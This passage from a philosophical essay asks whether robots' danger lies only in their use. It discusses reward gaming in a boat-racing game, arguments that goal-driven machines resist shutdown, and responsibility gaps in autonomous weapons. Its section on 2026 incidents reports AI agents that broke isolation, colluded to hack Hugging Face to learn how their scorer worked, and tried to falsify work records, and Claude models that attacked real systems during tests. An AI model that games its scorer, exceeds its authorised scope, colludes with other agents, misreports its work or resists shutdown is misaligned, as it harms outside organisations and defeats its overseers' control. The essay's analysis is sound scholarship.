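Changing the equipment reduces the harm even if people are as careless as before, as with the railway bridge in Durham. A supporter of the use claim could blame many of the maintenance deaths on carelessness, since somebody should have cut the power first. But a robot arm waiting for its next part looks exactly like one that is switched off. A fence with a gate that cuts the power when opened protects a worker who forgets the switch.

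### Four positions

Without the third premise, denying that robots are intelligent does not support the claim that their danger lies only in their use. Nor does that claim show that robots lack intelligence, because a robot could think and still harm people only when its owner told it to. People can therefore accept or reject each claim separately, and each of the four combinations, or something close to it, has at least one supporter.

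Bishop is the best example of someone who argues that computers cannot understand anything but does not accept that their danger lies only in their use. Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might redesign itself and supersede us. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop (2014) replied that computers will never have all our mental abilities but may still threaten humanity's future, for instance as autonomous weapons. He feared that poorly designed systems on opposing sides could react to each other and turn a dangerous situation into a catastrophe.

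| | The danger lies in use | The danger does not lie only in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are not intelligent** | Floridi | Bishop |
| **Robots are, or might be, intelligent** | Bryson and Kime | Prescott |

None of them fits perfectly. Floridi also blames designers, so he accepts the use claim only in a broad sense. Bishop objects to computation and would object just as much to a computer that modelled a mind, so he accepts the conclusion of the method argument but not the argument. His worry is also partly about use, since governments would have to deploy the weapons.

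Bryson and Kime accept that machines have language and reasoning, but they think the public greatly overestimates how intelligent machines generally are. Prescott doubts both claims but does not assert the opposite of either.

Sharkey told Times Higher Education that the danger of armed robots was "here today rather than in some distant future". His position is harder to classify because he blames both the people, as Floridi does, and the machines' limits, as Bishop does.

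Bryson and Kime can still fall back on their claim that the real dangers of AI "are no different from those of other artifacts in our culture", which the boiler example does not refute. On this view, robots can be dangerous in themselves, but only in the way that boilers are, by breaking down or being badly made. A machine that pursues a goal challenges this view because it can do harm while working very well.

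### A goal that leaves something out

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it for the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that this would teach it to race. Instead, the program steered its boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

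Unlike the boiler, which failed to work as designed, the boat program did what its makers had trained it to do, and the better it became, the further it got from what they wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), argue that such a mismatch would be dangerous in a machine with enough power over the world. Bostrom imagines a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and does so by paralysing their faces.

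They also argue that a competent machine would tend to seek resources and avoid being turned off, even if nobody had given it a desire for power or survival, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot bring the coffee if somebody has switched it off.

Russell has also pointed out what happens to the things a goal does not mention. A machine that is looking for the best score will often push them to extremes. Suppose a hospital robot weighing 100 kilograms delivers trays, and its score is simply its speed, v, in metres per second. It will go as fast as its motors allow. The energy it carries into a collision is

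½ × 100 × v²

which is 12.5 joules at half a metre per second and 200 joules at two metres per second. Now suppose the engineers subtract a penalty for speed, so that the score is

v − cv²

The best speed is then 1/(2c). If c is 0.5, the robot travels at one metre per second and would hit a patient with 50 joules. If the engineers leave the penalty out, nothing in the robot's objective favours slowing down.

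All of this can happen without the robot understanding what a patient is. Understanding would probably help, since a human porter who is told to hurry knows without being told that he shouldn't knock anyone over. Floridi says today's machines have successful agency without intelligence, and that phrase describes quite well what Bostrom and Russell are afraid of.

People do choose the goal, which is the usual reply, and Russell would agree, because he wants them to choose differently. But the nurses did not choose the score, and they may be following the robot's manual exactly. If the engineer's choice of a score also counts as "use", the claim that danger lies only in use becomes as empty as it did with the faulty brakes. Engineers also don't choose everything that follows from a score. The OpenAI researchers chose to reward points, but nobody chose to have the boat circle in a lagoon to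 collect them.

Russell's own remedy is to change the robot's design. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, considers a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The expected value is 6 − 4 = 2 if it goes ahead and 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits and lets the owner switch it off whenever the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so this robot does best by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off.

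A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would gain nothing by waiting. The same owner with the same switch is therefore safer with an uncertain robot than with a certain one, provided she can recognise a bad action.

A better objection to Bostrom and Russell concerns competence. A vacuum cleaner with a badly chosen goal might knock over a vase, but it will not outwit anyone who wants to unplug it. The worst scenarios depend on a machine that plans better than people do, and a sceptic might think that such planning requires real understanding, which engineered machines will never have. This position is consistent, and it would make the first claim relevant to the worst dangers. But Floridi cannot hold it, because he says that agents can now succeed without intelligence. In any case, we have to find out how competent machines can become by observing what they do.

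### Two break-ins in 2026

Two series of incidents in 2026 show how far use, defects and training can each contribute to harm. Both involved AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were not robots, but engineers also use language models to direct robots, including the humanoid that cleared up a kitchen it had never seen.

In July, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

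This was partly a result of how the agents were used. OpenAI was deliberately testing their hacking skills, though it had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. There were also two defects. The barriers between the agents leaked, and many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks.

The rest came from the trained systems. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and then joined it. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

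They did not need to do any of this to get a good score. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they expected it to check how they had obtained those answers, which OpenAI had not built it to do.

The investigation has limits. The agents' activity filled more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope, as Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains in a summary with the same title, so we cannot tell from the investigation how much blame belongs to OpenAI's precautions and how much to the models. He adds that the agents under investigation tried to falsify records of their work but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

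According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them. The question makes sense even without the word "motives", which someone who denies that machines think may dislike. OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. If they were mainly after information about the scoring, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

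The other incidents happened at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its assessment in September. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In the most serious, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen systems installed it.

Here too, people had told the models to attack a target, in this case a fictional one. The test instructions wrongly said there was no internet connection and didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In July Anthropic concluded that the incidents it then knew about were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

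By September Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, and could not find a single cause in the training.

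One of Anthropic's experiments came close to keeping the users the same while changing the artefact. In a simulated version of an exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The instructions and surroundings were the same, so the difference came from the models. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% rate may be a poor guide to what they would do in reality.

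Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate too. It believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, and that models are unlikely to behave this way unless someone asks them to attack something. Both points support the view that danger comes mainly from use and defects. But a fault in the test does not explain why one model would do more damage than another under the same fault.

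The evidence also partly supports Bryson and Kime. They said that we should not fear a machine's motives, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the task. Unlike a boiler, the models did harm by pursuing a task that people had given them, much as the boat program did. This kind of danger does not depend on whether the models understood anything.

### Who answers for the harm

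A supporter of the use claim could accept all this and still insist that only people are responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may do something that neither its owner nor its maker could have predicted. We cannot blame the machine either. The robot that learned to pass behind the toddler is the sort of case he had in mind.

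Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make choices they had not predicted. Its commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

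The first claim bears on Sparrow's argument, which concerns a weapon that acts for reasons of its own. If the weapon is only a complicated mechanism, the officer who launches it seems more like one who fires a shell that may land in the wrong place, and he is responsible for taking that risk. So the less intelligent the weapon is, the narrower Sparrow's responsibility gap becomes.

Chrisley thinks the gap is mostly an illusion. Volkswagen reportedly blamed the death in Baunatal on human error "rather than a problem with the robot", and he replied that a problem with the robot would also have been human error, by whoever designed it, installed it or failed to anticipate the problem. He fears that people will scapegoat the robot. His argument works well for faults that somebody should have foreseen. A company that sells a robot that learns its own routes could not have predicted that particular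 toddler on that particular floor, but it can certainly predict that some homes will have toddlers. But Chrisley admits that some industrial accidents are nobody's fault, and those are the ones that interest Matthias.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied differently in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them. We already accept that a bridge may collapse even if every engineer worked carefully, and we deal with that risk by deciding how safe a bridge has to be.

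In practice, the greater danger may be that the person nearest the machine gets the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was careless, but the software would have had the same flaw even if she had been paying attention.

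### The talks on autonomous weapons

Anti-personnel landmines are among the least intelligent weapons. They cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and they can kill people for decades after the army that laid them has left. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty banning them.

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons. A group of government experts known as the GGE on LAWS ("lethal autonomous weapons systems") has been drafting possible rules. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, and the description does not mention intelligence.

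The draft combines the view that people alone are responsible with the view that some weapons are dangerous in themselves. It states that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But it also prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, and tells states not to make or stockpile the latter. It restricts other weapons according to how people use them, for example by limiting the area and time in which they operate. It would also have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission, including by learning during an operation, unless a person intervenes. This would remove some of the unpredictability that Matthias and Sparrow worried about.

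The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the sentence about responsibility in March but told the experts that it means little without "meaningful human control" of the weapons. That is close to Sparrow's view. A commander can sign a form accepting responsibility for whatever a weapon does, but his signature will not protect anyone if he cannot influence which targets the weapon chooses.

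The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next, and any one of them could block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules. Most participating governments replied that nobody had written those laws with automated targeting in mind. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

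In *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. On 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise under which the experts will "elaborate" an agreement in 2027 and 2028. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

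Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. States will not decide whether the new rules will be binding until the experts have finished writing them.
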